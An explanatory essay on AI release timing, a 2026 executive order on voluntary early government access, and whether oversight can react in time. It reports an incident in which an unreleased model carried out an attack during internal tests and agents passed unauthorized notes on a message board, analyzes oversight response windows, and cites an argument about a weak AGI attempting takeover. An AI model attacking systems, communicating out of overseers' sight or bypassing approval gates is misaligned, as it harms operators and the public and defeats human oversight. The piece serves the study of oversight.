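The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed in June 2026, calls for a voluntary system of early access. Developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The early-access period therefore ends at the first release to partners, which may come before the public launch. The order covers only models whose ability to find and exploit security weaknesses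 passes a threshold, and it rules out any mandatory license.

Thirty days is also a maximum, so a company that takes part could offer less. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Whether 30 days is enough depends on what the testers are looking for. They can measure a model's hacking ability in days by running many copies in parallel. They are less likely to find behavior that appears only after agents have worked together for a week, because 30 days fits only about four such trials in a row.

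A company can also delay a model for as long as it likes. After the July incident, OpenAI paused training of its latest models intended for deployment. It moved staff to security and safety work, and ran smaller training runs and tests to check how its models behaved before going ahead with the largest run. This gave people time to look for problems before any customer could use the models.

Delaying a release doesn't prevent harm from a model that the company is already using internally. A model that OpenAI never planned to release carried out most of the July attack during internal tests. The 30-day countdown to release would never have started for that model, although the executive order allows developers to consult the government about models still in development. The first unauthorized note between agents appeared even earlier, in a training run. For such risks, the time for precautions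 ends when a developer first lets a model use tools, which may be months before customers hear of the model.

### Who benefits from delay

Suppose a system must write 100,000 tokens and wait 20 minutes for other computers before it can do irreversible harm, and the first detectable sign appears as it starts. At 54 tokens per second, writing takes 31 minutes, which leaves 51 minutes to intervene. At 750 tokens per second, writing takes about two minutes, which leaves 22 minutes. The table shows whether three kinds of oversight would be fast enough, assuming each one recognizes the problem.

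| Oversight | Response time | 51-minute window | 22-minute window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic stop | 10 seconds | In time | In time |
| Alert to an engineer, who has 30 minutes to decide | 31 minutes | In time | Too late |
| Someone checks the logs once a day | Up to 24 hours | Almost always too late | Almost always too late |

Slower output changes the result only for the engineer, who is already watching and needs more time, and makes almost no difference to the company that checks its logs once a day. Knight's staff had an hour and a half before the market opened, but the time didn't help because nobody was reading the emails. OpenAI took eight days to get an alert, so an attack half as fast would still have ended before the company knew about it.

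Long waits outside the model are more useful for intervening. If a money transfer takes a day to clear, or a lab takes a week to make a protein, someone who notices late may still be able to cancel the transfer or the order. Operators can also create such waits, for example by requiring a person's approval before an agent deletes data or gains new access. This works only as long as the agent can't bypass the approval.

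Delay can also help the AI. *A "weak" AGI may attempt an unlikely-to-succeed takeover* points out that slowing down training runs postpones the arrival of competing models, giving each existing model more time to plan and act. A pause in testing doesn't give the model more time to plan if the developer also stops running it. When OpenAI paused its tests in early July, the agents from those runs lost their messages. The company had two days to learn what the agents had been doing, but its incident leaders didn't realize how important the message board was, and the tests resumed on July 7.
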